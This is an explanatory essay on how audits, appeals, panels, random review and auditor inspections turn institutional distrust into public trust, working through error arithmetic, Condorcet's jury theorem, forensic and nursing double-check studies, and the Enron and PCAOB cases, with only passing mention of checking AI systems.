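# How auditing, appeal and review build trust in institutions, and whether they can do so for AI decisions

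## What it means to build trust out of distrust

A company that sells shares to the public must publish accounts every year, and most people who buy the shares have no way of checking them. They rely on the accounts anyway, largely because the law requires an outside firm of accountants to examine the company's books and sign a report on them. Every such company is audited, whether or not anyone suspects its finance director, so an honest finance director has no reason to take offence.

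Structured distrust means having rules under which others routinely check an actor's work, whether or not anyone suspects that actor. Some authors call it institutionalised distrust. Here, the first decision-maker is the person, body or system whose work is checked, and the checker is whoever examines it. Courts, tax offices and laboratories all have versions of these rules. The rules are based on the assumption that people will err or cheat, but when they work, they make strangers more willing to depend on one another. A newer question is whether they can also make people more willing to rely on software that helps decide who gets a welfare payment or a job interview, and on the companies that build the most capable AI models.

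### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In *Trust* (1999), the Polish sociologist Piotr Sztompka defines trust as a bet on what other people will do, according to Freik's Russian review, *Доверие* (2002). The bet combines an expectation about how someone will behave with an action that stakes something on it. A man who thinks his bank is honest but keeps his savings under the mattress has only the expectation. A person who fully controls the outcome has no need for trust. Sztompka also treats distrust as a bet, but a negative one, in which a person expects harm and takes steps against it. He uses "mistrust" for the neutral state in which someone withholds both trust and distrust.

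Trustworthiness is a quality of the party being trusted. It is how far an actor or a process deserves reliance, regardless of how people feel about it. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, warn that the public's trust in AI systems may not match the systems' merits. The difference matters because trust is not good in itself. Cook, Hardin and Levi (2009), in *Whom Can We Trust?*, point out that trusting strangers may end badly, and that a society can sensibly want its members to be trustworthy without wanting them to trust everybody. Sztompka similarly holds that trusting the trustworthy and distrusting the untrustworthy both serve people well, while the mismatches do damage. He allows one exception. A little unearned trust at the start can help, since people who never extend trust have little chance of winning it.

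Reliance means acting on someone's work, whether or not you trust them. A taxpayer who distrusts the tax office, for example, cannot switch to another one. Bertsou (2019), in *Rethinking political distrust*, describes most dealings between citizens and the state as a trapped relationship, in which people may have to depend on agents they think unfit. Heavy use of a service is therefore poor evidence that its users trust it, and no evidence that it deserves their trust.

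Sztompka lists the cues that outsiders use to judge trustworthiness. The first three are reputation, present performance and appearance, and Freik notes his warning that people can manipulate all of them. Sztompka then adds features of the surroundings, above all accountability, meaning that somebody can detect a breach and punish it. Structured distrust works mainly through accountability. An investor who knows nothing about the finance director may still know that an auditor will check her figures and that she could go to prison if they are false.

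The investor is still trusting someone, but part of her bet is now on the auditor instead of the company. Sztompka describes pyramids of trust, in which confidence in one party rests on confidence in others who vouch for it. The whole pyramid therefore depends on whether the parties at the bottom are trustworthy. Every arrangement of this kind raises the question of who checks the checker, and may leave it unanswered.

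### Two reasons for checking anyone

People who trust others make themselves vulnerable. In *Trust in Institutions and Governance*, Alfano and Huijts name three ways trust can go wrong: the trusted party may be unlucky, be incompetent or betray the trust. A checker can do little about bad luck except help distinguish it from bad work. Checks are meant to deal with incompetence and betrayal, and these two problems need different checks.

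Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes lack of competence from wrong incentives. He counts money and the hope of repeat business as incentives, but also boredom and a lack of time to form one's own judgement. Bertsou makes a finer distinction in describing how citizens judge politicians, whom they may find incompetent, unethical, or committed to interests that clash with their own. An official who takes bribes differs from one who honestly serves a rival group, but for the design of checks both raise a problem of motive. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* (2026), drawing on earlier research, argues that people can trust and distrust the same party in different respects. A patient may fully trust a surgeon's skill but have less trust in her advice to operate if she earns a fee for each operation.

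Training will help a clerk who cannot read a balance sheet, but not one who has been bribed to misread it. Some safeguards address both incompetence and corruption, but not equally well. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite (1998), quoted by Laux, wrote of the jury that "through numbers we institutionalize distrust that some jurors are corruptible". Twelve people are harder to bribe than one, and a group may also judge better because individual biases can cancel out. But better judgement takes more people than protection against bribery does. Laux, following the political theorist Jon Elster, holds that a group of two is almost always too small to gain anything from pooling its judgements. Other safeguards reduce one problem but worsen the other. Replacing overseers at fixed intervals makes it harder for the people they oversee to win them over, but it also removes them at about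 the time they have learned the job.

### Where the idea comes from

In 1741 the Scottish philosopher David Hume reported a maxim among political writers that anyone designing a constitution should assume every man is a knave. He found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics and false in fact. He explained that people behave worse in groups than alone. A sense of honour restrains a man acting for himself, but it restrains him less when his party will applaud whatever he does to serve it. The designer of a constitution may therefore presume dishonesty without believing that most people are dishonest, and structured distrust has depended on this distinction ever since.

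James Madison applied the maxim to the design of a government in *Federalist 51*, published in February 1788 as one of a series of newspaper essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the United States Constitution. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote, and since men would also run the government, it had to control both the governed and itself. Elections were the main control, but experience had taught the need for "auxiliary precautions" as well. Madison proposed dividing power among separate branches and giving the people in each branch the legal means to resist the others and, through their own ambition, a personal motive to do so. The design doesn't depend on officials being virtuous, because they protect the public by defending their own power. Madison saw the same policy in private affairs, wherever people arrange offices so that each can check another. The policy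 guards against bad incentives, but it helps much less when all the branches are honestly mistaken about the same thing.

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, argued that a legislature should publish its debates and votes so that the public could check its work. In his essay on political tactics, written around the time of the French Revolution, he accepted the objection that publicity is a system of distrust. He replied that every good political institution is founded on distrust, and that the people who most warrant it are those who hold great power and face great temptation to abuse it. But he also listed public confidence among the benefits of publicity, because people tend to imagine the worst about what is kept secret and have less reason to suspect an assembly that anyone can observe. Bentham had thus made the whole argument from distrust to trust some two centuries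 before sociologists named it. Its weak point is that it relies on the public taking the trouble to look.

Sztompka named this idea and developed a theory of it. *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy* (Sztompka, 1997) traces people's trust in others to their own estimate of the other party's trustworthiness, a general trustfulness acquired while growing up, and the culture of trust around them. Clear norms, stability, transparency and accountability favour such a culture, and he argues that democracy contributes to all of them by institutionalising distrust. Laux, who has since applied the idea to human oversight of AI, lists twelve democratic principles from Sztompka's version of the argument, and Freik counts ten in Sztompka's later book. Each principle is based on a suspicion. Elections are held at fixed intervals on the assumption that rulers would otherwise stay in office, and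 an institution's powers are limited on the assumption that it would otherwise enlarge them. Independent courts, due process and open communication are on the list for similar reasons. Sztompka says that together such rules offer "backup or insurance for those who would be ready to risk trust".

Sztompka contrasts this with autocracy, where the rulers demand trust directly. Citizens are required to have unconditional faith in the leader or the system, censorship keeps out information that might weaken it, and the police punish lapses. The rulers also treat their subjects as suspects. He argues that this produces distrust everywhere. In communist Poland, people doubted whatever came from official sources and naively believed almost anything from private ones.

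Poland is also Sztompka's main test of the theory, but it is a weak one. Trust recovered there from the mid-1990s, after a long slump that followed the first reforms, and he partly credits the new constitution and elections that had peacefully changed the government. But in Freik's summary he also credits strong economic growth, the prospect of joining Western alliances and the arrival of a new generation, and we cannot tell from one country's history how much each contributed. The wider record does not fit the theory neatly either. In *Worrying about trust*, Sztompka calls it a puzzle that trust in rulers and institutions has steadily declined while democracy was spreading across the world.

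His second claim may explain part of the puzzle. He argued that checks support trust best when they stay in the background as insurance and people use them sparingly, after serious breaches. Constant use of controls signals that something is wrong with the system. Citizens conclude that others are cheating, or that the authorities regard them as cheats, and the resulting distrust seems to call for more control. In a society that starts with more trust, people use the same checks only occasionally, and each time they see a rare abuse corrected.

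This claim is hard to reconcile with the company audit, which takes place every year whether or not anything has gone wrong. It is easier to accept if one separates inspecting from intervening. Auditors inspect every listed company, so an audit does not imply suspicion of any one of them, but a run of refused signatures and prosecutions would alarm investors. Sztompka does not seem to make this distinction, though. He writes about control in general, and people who fill in forms for an inspector every week could easily feel distrusted even if the inspector never finds a fault. Another problem is that when a check lies idle, outsiders can hardly tell whether there is nothing to catch or the check has stopped catching problems. The theory alone cannot settle whether checks raise or lower people's trust, or by how much, so this has to be measured.

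Braithwaite argued that distrust damages friendships and workplaces, so people have good reason to want more trust between them. But more trust also creates more chances to betray it. His solution was to build distrust deep into the structure of institutions so that people can more safely trust each other in person. For example, if a sports club requires two signatures on every cheque, members can treat the treasurer as a friend, because the rule protects the money whoever holds the post and doesn't imply suspicion of the current treasurer.

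People can create such rules without a state. Cook, Hardin and Levi cite research on the Maghribi traders, medieval merchants who dealt over long distances and drew up their own procedures for judging who was reliable. A trader who cheated risked losing income, standing and friends. The arrangement depended on a shared written language and on profits large enough to be worth protecting, which limits where else it could work. In large modern societies, government is the main source of such backing. It lets strangers begin with small risks and partly insures them against trusting the wrong person.

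### Distrust in the rules and distrust among citizens

Bertsou argues that seeing suspicious citizens as a democratic asset confuses liberal distrust with political distrust. Liberal distrust, the tradition of Hume, Madison and Bentham, is a reason for building safeguards. Political distrust is a negative attitude that people actually hold towards their government or its institutions. The safeguards exist to give citizens less cause for that attitude, and once they are in place the system relies on trust. If people remain distrustful, they think either that the officials are unworthy or, worse, that the safeguards do not work. Bertsou adds that distrust is more than a lack of trust, since someone with no opinion of the water regulator neither trusts nor distrusts it.

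She acknowledges that groups that have suffered discrimination have had good grounds to distrust the authorities, and that their protests have sometimes improved the law. She argues that distrust helps when people can replace a bad official or reform a bad office. But when one government after another looks unworthy of trust, people begin to doubt elections and accountability themselves, and a distrustful population is hard to govern even for a government that deserves trust. Müller (2026), in *Political Trust in the New Age of Autocratization*, likewise sees many legitimate roles for distrust in a democracy but holds that citizens must at least be able to assume that their fellow citizens are committed to it.

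None of this makes high trust a goal in itself. *Does political trust strengthen democracy?* (Kołczyńska and Bürkner, 2026) examines the question across countries and over time. Kołczyńska summarizes the effects as conditional and uneven, with rising trust sometimes even conducive to democratic decline. We would expect this if what matters is whether institutions deserve trust.

Bertsou's distinction holds up well, although some safeguards complicate it because they do nothing until a dissatisfied person uses them. Bentham's publicity works only if people read what is published, and a court of appeal can act only when someone who thinks the first court got it wrong brings a case. Cook, Hardin and Levi similarly write that healthy scepticism keeps officials responsive only if the institution is designed to be transparent, so that wary citizens have information they can use.

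### Six arrangements

The main forms of structured distrust differ in the question they answer and in who starts them.

An audit examines an organisation's claims or conduct against a standard, usually by sampling, and ends in a report that others rely on. It checks whether the organisation does what it says it does, and a law or contract usually requires it on a fixed schedule. In an appeal, a person harmed by a decision asks another body to reconsider whether the decision was right. In random review, a lottery picks the cases, so the checker also sees decisions that nobody complained about and can estimate how often the office decides wrongly. Regulation gives a public authority power to license, inspect and punish across a whole activity. The regulator decides whether a firm may carry on the activity and checks whether it keeps to the rules, and can open an inquiry without waiting for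 a complaint.

The remaining two arrangements, replication and proof checking, deal with claims to knowledge. Replication means testing a published claim again with new data, and any researcher with the means can do it. Proof checking is used in mathematics and computing. A program such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, which establishes whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The proof's author often starts the check, so that strangers can believe the result without taking anyone's word for it.

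## When a second check reduces error, and when it adds error

All six arrangements add a second judgement, which can correct a mistake but can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the aim is fewer errors, a check is worth having only when it corrects more mistakes than it introduces.

### The arithmetic of review

Take an office that decides claims for a welfare benefit. The first decision-maker gets a fraction e of the claims wrong. A checker then goes through all of them. The checker catches and corrects a share c of the wrong decisions, but also overturns a share f of the right ones. Two kinds of error remain: those the checker missed, e(1 − c), and those the checker introduced, (1 − e)f. The final error rate is their sum:

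e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the office errs in 10% of cases and the checker overturns 5% of correct decisions. Out of 1,000 claims, the office gets 100 wrong and 900 right. A checker who catches 80% of errors corrects 80 decisions but reverses 45 correct ones, which leaves 65 wrong, or 6.5%. A checker who catches only 40% of errors corrects 40 decisions and also reverses 45 correct ones. That leaves 105 wrong, or 10.5%, which is more than the 100 there would have been without a check.

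The check therefore reduces error only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes:

ec > (1 − e)f

In this example the checker must catch more than 45% of the errors. The condition becomes harder to meet as the first decision-maker improves. If the office errs in only 1% of cases, the same checker turns about 50 of the 990 correct decisions into errors. Even if the checker catches all ten original errors, the office ends up with about five times as many errors as it started with. This is one argument for reviewing only the cases somebody has reason to doubt, since e is higher among them.

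The formula weights all errors equally, which is often wrong. In breast screening, a missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm. If an original error by the office does k times as much harm as an error the checker introduces, the condition becomes kec > (1 − e)f. The weak checker in the example is then worth having if k exceeds 1.125.

Few offices know their own c and f, because measuring them takes cases with a known right answer, which laboratories can create. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), 60 people searched simulated mammograms for a rare letter E hidden among Fs and visual noise. People working alone found 40% of the targets. Pairs who inspected the same images one after the other, without seeing each other's marks, together found 71%. Their false alarms also rose, from 1.6 to 3.0 over 320 images, but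 this increase was small compared with the roughly eleven more targets they found.

### Panels and Condorcet's theorem

An institution can ask several people to decide the same case and follow the majority, instead of having one person review another's decision. If three judges each err 10% of the time, independently of one another, all three are wrong in 0.1% of cases. Exactly two are wrong in 2.7%, because there are three possible pairs, and the probability that a given pair errs while the third judge is right is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9. The majority is therefore wrong in 2.8% of cases. With five such judges, the figure falls to 0.9%.

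The French mathematician Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, the theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, greater than one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters, approaching certainty as the group grows. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

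Real panels rarely meet either condition. Members differ in ability, and adding weaker ones can increase error. If two judges who each err 30% of the time join one who errs 10% of the time, the majority is wrong in 13.2% of cases, which is more often than the best judge alone.

Independence is harder still to achieve. A secret ballot prevents voters from influencing one another but does not guarantee independence, because they may still have heard the same lying witness, learned the same faulty method or sat in the same hot room. These common causes produce shared errors, mistakes that several people make for the same reason.

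Suppose that in half of all cases some common cause leads the three judges to the same answer, and that this answer is wrong 10% of the time. In the other half they err independently, as before. Each judge still errs in 10% of cases, but the majority is now wrong in 6.4% of them (half of 10% plus half of 2.8%). Using five judges lowers the figure only to 5.4%, and no number of judges can bring it below 5%.

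Misleading evidence can reverse Condorcet's result. If a convincing liar gives each juror a 70% chance of reaching the wrong verdict, a majority of three reaches it 78% of the time, and a larger jury is even more likely to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later theorem, by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, that allows for such cases. Under this theorem, larger groups still do better overall, but their accuracy levels off at roughly the share of cases in which the evidence points to the right verdict.

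### How much checkers share each other's errors

*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* provides one of the few direct measurements of second checks. Examiners judged a set of prints, then judged the same prints again some months later. In the first round, they wrongly ruled out the true source of a print in 8.8% of the relevant comparisons. The study estimates that an independent second examiner would contradict 81% of those errors and confirm the other 19%. If examiners' errors were unrelated, a second examiner would confirm only about 9%, so examiners do share some errors. Even so, a catch rate of about 80% matches that of the strong checker in the benefit office. In the second round, the original examiners did not repeat 70% of their own errors, which suggests that many were lapses that a fresh look could correct.

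These estimates assume that the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion. In March 2004 the FBI's laboratory matched a print found near the scene of the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. He spent 14 days in custody before the FBI withdrew the match, after Spanish police had traced the print to an Algerian man. The laboratory's method already ended with a verification step. In *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General recalls that its investigators found no deliberate misconduct but blamed systemic problems in the laboratory. Among other changes, they recommended blind verification to guard against bias.

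*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* calls nonblind verification worse than ineffective, because it gives the impression that two experts reached the same conclusion independently. It cites a European study of firearm examinations in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. The gap was wider when the first examiner had the higher professional status. This is good evidence that knowing the first conclusion sways the second examiner, but it doesn't by itself show that blind checks are five times better, since some of the extra disagreements may be the second examiner's own mistakes, which belong under f.

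For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. Hospital rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses, and nurses complied more than 90% of the time. But only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second. The study found no significant link between the required checks and fewer errors, although its margin of uncertainty does not rule out a moderate benefit. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses checked.

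When nurses chose to make a second check that the rules did not require, the odds of an error were 29% lower. They may have paid more attention to checks they thought necessary, but an observational study cannot establish that. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of this research, recommends that the second nurse work from the original order and look at the first nurse's verification only afterwards. Independence is also a concern when one AI model checks another, and researchers have measured how often such models make the same mistakes.

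### How rare checks can deter cheating

The formula so far treats e as fixed, but people may behave differently when they know that someone could examine their work. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) recalled driving late to a student's oral examination at Columbia University in the 1960s. He weighed the chance and size of a parking fine against the price of a car park, then parked illegally on the street. He developed the idea into a theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment*.

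In the simplest model, cheating is worthwhile when the gain exceeds the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. If an employee can gain $500 by padding an expense claim and would lose $10,000 if caught, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 5%. The employer can therefore leave most claims unread, as long as employees can't predict which ones it will read. An employer that reads every claim filed in January and none in other months checks about one claim in twelve, which is above the 5% threshold, but its staff can still pad their claims safely from February to December.

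An inaccurate checker weakens deterrence, because honest people then risk punishment too. If p is the chance that the employer examines a claim, a cheat expects to lose pc times the penalty and an honest employee expects to lose pf times the penalty. The penalty deters cheating only if the gain from cheating is smaller than the difference, p(c − f) times the penalty. If the employer reads one claim in twenty and its checker has the 80% and 5% rates from the benefit office, the difference is $375. Padding a claim by $500 is then profitable again, and the employer needs to read slightly more than one claim in fifteen to deter it.

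Raising the penalty looks cheaper than checking more often, since a large fine costs little more to collect than a small one. But nobody can pay more than they own, and a heavier penalty also hurts the innocent people whom the checker wrongly condemns. The calculation also assumes that people know the odds and weigh them, which may describe an embezzler fairly well but not a clerk who sincerely misunderstands the rules. An office can correct honest errors only in the cases it reviews, although the prospect of review may make people more careful. The economist Steven Shavell has compared random monitoring with appeals as ways of making decision-makers more careful.

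### Why more checkers can mean less checking

The catch rate can also change. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards on nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less safe. He gave three reasons. A single fault can defeat several guards at once, for example when one of them secretly works for the attackers. Each guard may also leave the work to the others, and people who feel well protected may take greater risks.

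Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, sets out his model of the second problem. A lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's individual chance. Bunn then changes one assumption, so that each additional guard reduces everyone's chance by 15% of its current value. If the guards act independently and one success is enough, the two versions give these chances of stopping the attack:

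| Guards | Each addition takes off 15 points | Each addition takes off 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

In the first version, a third guard does slight harm and a sixth makes the force useless. In the second, extra guards soon add little but do no serious damage. Bunn considers the second more plausible, since many sites around the world employ large guard forces. He points out that badly outnumbered guards may simply run away, and that a larger force can afford a rule that nobody performs a critical task alone. His main objection is that no public data showed how strong Sagan's effects were. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) describes a later simulation built on Sagan's three hypotheses. The simulation supported two of them, but it cannot supply the missing data.

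Laboratory experiments have since measured this shirking. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants watched an automated system for failures while doing other tasks. Those who worked in pairs and believed that only the team's result counted made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures each than people working alone. Together, the two did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person.

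The mammogram experiments were more encouraging. In the blind version, nobody reduced their effort. In a second version, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from a reliable partner. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, who knew that a colleague would see their work. But when the supposed partner missed every target in the last quarter of the test, second inspectors found about as many as people working alone. In an earlier study, second inspectors who had several tasks at once cut their effort considerably, and Cymek suggests that workload may explain the difference. All these experiments were small and lasted hours at most, so they are weak evidence about a checker who has found nothing wrong for ten years.

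### Who checks the checkers

A checker can also err, shirk or take a bribe. The Roman satirist Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets over his wife. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) treated this as a design problem. If every guard needs another guard, a society would need an endless supply of them, which is impossible. But Hurwicz observed that people do enforce many rules reasonably well, so the chain of guards must end somewhere.

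Guards can check each other, so that there is no unwatched guard at the top. In Hurwicz's example, the first of three guards watches the treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. Madison's branches of government follow a similar plan. This works only if being watched keeps people honest, and nothing in the design prevents the three guards from splitting the treasure.

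Random repeat checks make it practical to check auditors at several levels. A backcheck is an unannounced repeat measurement that tests whether the auditor reported truthfully. Because rare checks can deter false reports, each level can be far smaller than the one below. If inspectors visit 10,000 sites, a second team can revisit 500 of them, a third team can revisit 25, and a senior official can revisit one, which adds only about 5% to the work. Managers can also plant cases whose answers they already know. Airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans to keep screeners alert to rare threats, and could use the same images to measure how many each screener misses.

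Someone still has to run these tests honestly. If everyone knows that the senior official takes bribes, the third team has little to fear, and so neither does the second. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials ended the scheme with a sting operation. He thinks they acted out of self-interest, because the arrests advanced their careers and protected them from blame. He also believes that there are people, whom he calls intervenors, whose own ethics rule out corruption and who have the power to restrain others, though they may be rare.

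Bentham's remedy is publicity, which lets anyone check the auditor at the top of the chain. If that auditor has to publish the evidence along with the verdict, any competent outsider can repeat the work. But when many people could do the checking, each may leave it to the others, like Sagan's guards.

The chain of checkers can also end with the people who rely on the result. Investors who lose faith in a company's auditor can sell their shares, and buyers can ignore a certificate that has proved worthless. No one has to keep them honest, because they bear the loss themselves. Taxpayers and others who cannot leave need another way to remove a bad checker. Hurwicz relies on voters, who can vote out officials for tolerating corruption below them. Both remedies depend on people noticing that the checking is bad, which they may do only after the damage is done.

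### Conditions for useful checking

Checking is likely to do more good than harm when these conditions hold:

1. The checker corrects more errors than he or she introduces, after allowing for how much harm each kind does, and the benefit justifies the cost of the check.
2. The checker's mistakes do not coincide with those of the first decision-maker. This usually requires going back to the original evidence before seeing the first answer.
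3. The checker gains nothing from a particular finding. This is a separate kind of independence, since an examiner whom nobody could bribe may still repeat a colleague's error.
4. The people under review cannot predict which cases the checker will examine, and cheating costs them more on average than it gains them.
5. Each checker answers for his or her own work, and someone tests it with repeat checks or planted cases.
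6. People who suffer from bad checking can find out about it, and can replace the checker or stop relying on the result.

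## Auditors: sampling, independence and who pays

Company auditors find most of these conditions hard to meet. They cannot check every transaction, so they depend on samples, and they work largely from records the company produced. The company also pays them, so they could lose its business by reporting bad news.

### The steps of a financial audit

The company's managers write the accounts, and each line contains several claims. If they report that customers owe the company $200 million, they are claiming that the debts are real, that the list is complete and that the customers will probably pay. Each claim needs its own test. To find invented sales, an auditor starts with an entry in the ledger and looks for a matching delivery. To find bills that the company left out, she has to start outside the ledger, for example with payments made just after the year ended, and work back to the ledger.

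The auditor also decides how large an error must be to matter. An error is material if it could change a reasonable investor's decision. Many auditors start from about 5% of pre-tax profit, which gives a threshold of $5 million for a company that earns $100 million. They may set it lower where a smaller error would matter, such as one that turns a loss into a profit.

Next she estimates where material errors are likely. A standard model multiplies three probabilities:

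audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to catch it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests also miss it. Suppose the auditor accepts an overall risk of 5%, and puts inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%. Her tests can then miss a material error 12.5% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.05. If she has no confidence in the business or its controls, she sets both risks at 100% and must bring detection risk down to 5%.

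That figure determines the size of the sample. In one common method, every dollar in the ledger has the same chance of selection, so large invoices are picked more often than small ones. If $5 million of the $200 million is false, each draw has a 2.5% chance of hitting a false item, and the chance that n draws all miss is 0.975ⁿ. The auditor needs 119 draws to get this below 5%, but only 83 to get it below 12.5%. The number of draws depends on the share of the ledger that is false, so a ledger ten times as large with the same share would need no more draws. This makes it feasible to audit very large companies. But a sample designed to catch material errors will often miss smaller ones. In the same ledger, 119 draws would miss a $1 million fraud about 55% of the time.

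The arithmetic also assumes that the auditor can recognise a false invoice. The company may have printed the invoice itself, so auditors give more weight to evidence from outsiders. They write to banks and customers to confirm balances, and they are supposed to receive the replies directly because these can be forged too. The Italian dairy group Parmalat collapsed in December 2003 after Bank of America disowned a letter stating that a Parmalat subsidiary held almost €4 billion with it. Deliberate fraud also undermines the risk model, which assumes that the company's controls and the auditor's tests fail independently. A manager who can override the controls can often forge the evidence that the auditor tests.

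Finally, the auditor signs an opinion. A clean opinion states that the accounts are fair in all material respects. She can instead give a qualified opinion that names an exception, state that the accounts as a whole are misleading, or decline to give an opinion because she could not get enough evidence. Most listed companies receive clean opinions, partly because managers usually correct the errors that auditors find.

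The opinion gives "reasonable assurance", which auditing standards describe as a high but not absolute level of assurance. The auditor does not promise that the accounts contain no errors, that nobody has stolen from the company, or that the business is sound. A company can publish honest accounts and still go bankrupt months later. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what auditors promise and what the public thinks they promise.

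### The audited company as the customer

A company that pays for its own audit may prefer a favourable report to an accurate one, whereas most customers want the service they pay for done well. The people who most need the audit to be accurate are investors, lenders or regulators. If the company also chooses the auditor, it can replace a strict one, which gives an auditor who wants to keep the work or win other clients a reason to be lenient.

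In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. They cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The same conflict of interest can affect audits of AI developers.

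The usual defence of this arrangement is that auditors need to protect their reputations. An auditor's signature is worth paying for only if outsiders trust it, so a large firm with thousands of clients should not risk its name to please one of them. The collapse of Enron, a Houston energy trading company, showed the limits of this argument. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits, partly by keeping partnerships that held debts and losses out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved those accounts. Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work in 2000.

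The $52 million was small for a firm with worldwide revenue of about $9 billion a year, but it mattered far more to Andersen's Houston office and the partners who handled the Enron account. The firm as a whole had every reason to protect its name, but the people making the decisions had a strong reason to keep Enron happy. One case cannot show that the consulting fees caused the bad audits, since the audit fee alone was worth keeping. The damage to Andersen's reputation was severe. Its employees destroyed Enron documents, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and clients left. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had all but disappeared.

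Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act bars audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, including the design of accounting systems they would later examine. It requires a committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, to choose the auditor, and it requires the partner in charge to hand the audit to another partner after five years. But the company still pays the auditor, and the directors who choose the auditor still serve the company. The act's other main remedy was to have someone check the auditors.

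### Inspecting the auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a private non-profit body that sets standards for auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and punishes violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, appoints its members and approves its budget. Most of its funding comes from a levy on listed companies and brokers. Audit firms therefore neither choose their inspector nor pay it directly.

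The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. Inspectors pick a number of audits from each firm and examine parts of them. The most closely watched result is the Part I.A deficiency rate, named after a section of the inspection reports. It is the share of inspected audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives the latest rates, based on 780 audits by 143 firms:

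| Firms inspected | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four in the US (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Six US members of global networks (Big Four, BDO, Grant Thornton) | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| US firms inspected every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |
| All firms | 38% | 23% |

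A deficient audit does not necessarily mean that the accounts were materially misstated, as the PCAOB (2026) says in its report on Deloitte, where inspectors faulted 3 of 64 audits. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's own association, likewise cautions in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that inspection findings are not meant as a comprehensive assessment of a firm. Even so, an auditor who skips the work may just be lucky that her client's accounts are right. Inspectors choose audits mainly by risk and only partly at random, so the deficiency rates are not estimates for all audits. If the inspectors choose well, the rate across all audits is lower.

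The fall in the Big Four's rate is large enough to raise a question about the inspectors. The firms' combined rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), an essay on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the odds that chance alone produced the latest drop, to 8%, at 1 in 14,000. The recent trend pointed to 14% or 17%. The essay suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed some of the inspectors' findings. Firms can privately contest a draft report, and the four final reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The essay acknowledges that one speculation here depends on another.

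Other figures fit the suspicion less well. Small US firms, which have little political influence, also improved a great deal. General leniency could explain that, but it should also have helped the foreign members of global networks, and their rate of problems rose slightly. The PCAOB's acting chair was already reporting better preliminary results in 2025, before the present chair took office. Canada's audit regulator, CPAB (2026), found significant problems in 23% of the files it inspected in 2025, down from 34% two years earlier, which suggests that auditors may have improved in both countries. But Canada's rate barely moved between 2024 and 2025, when the American rate fell sharply. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because US law keeps the draft findings and the firms' challenges secret.

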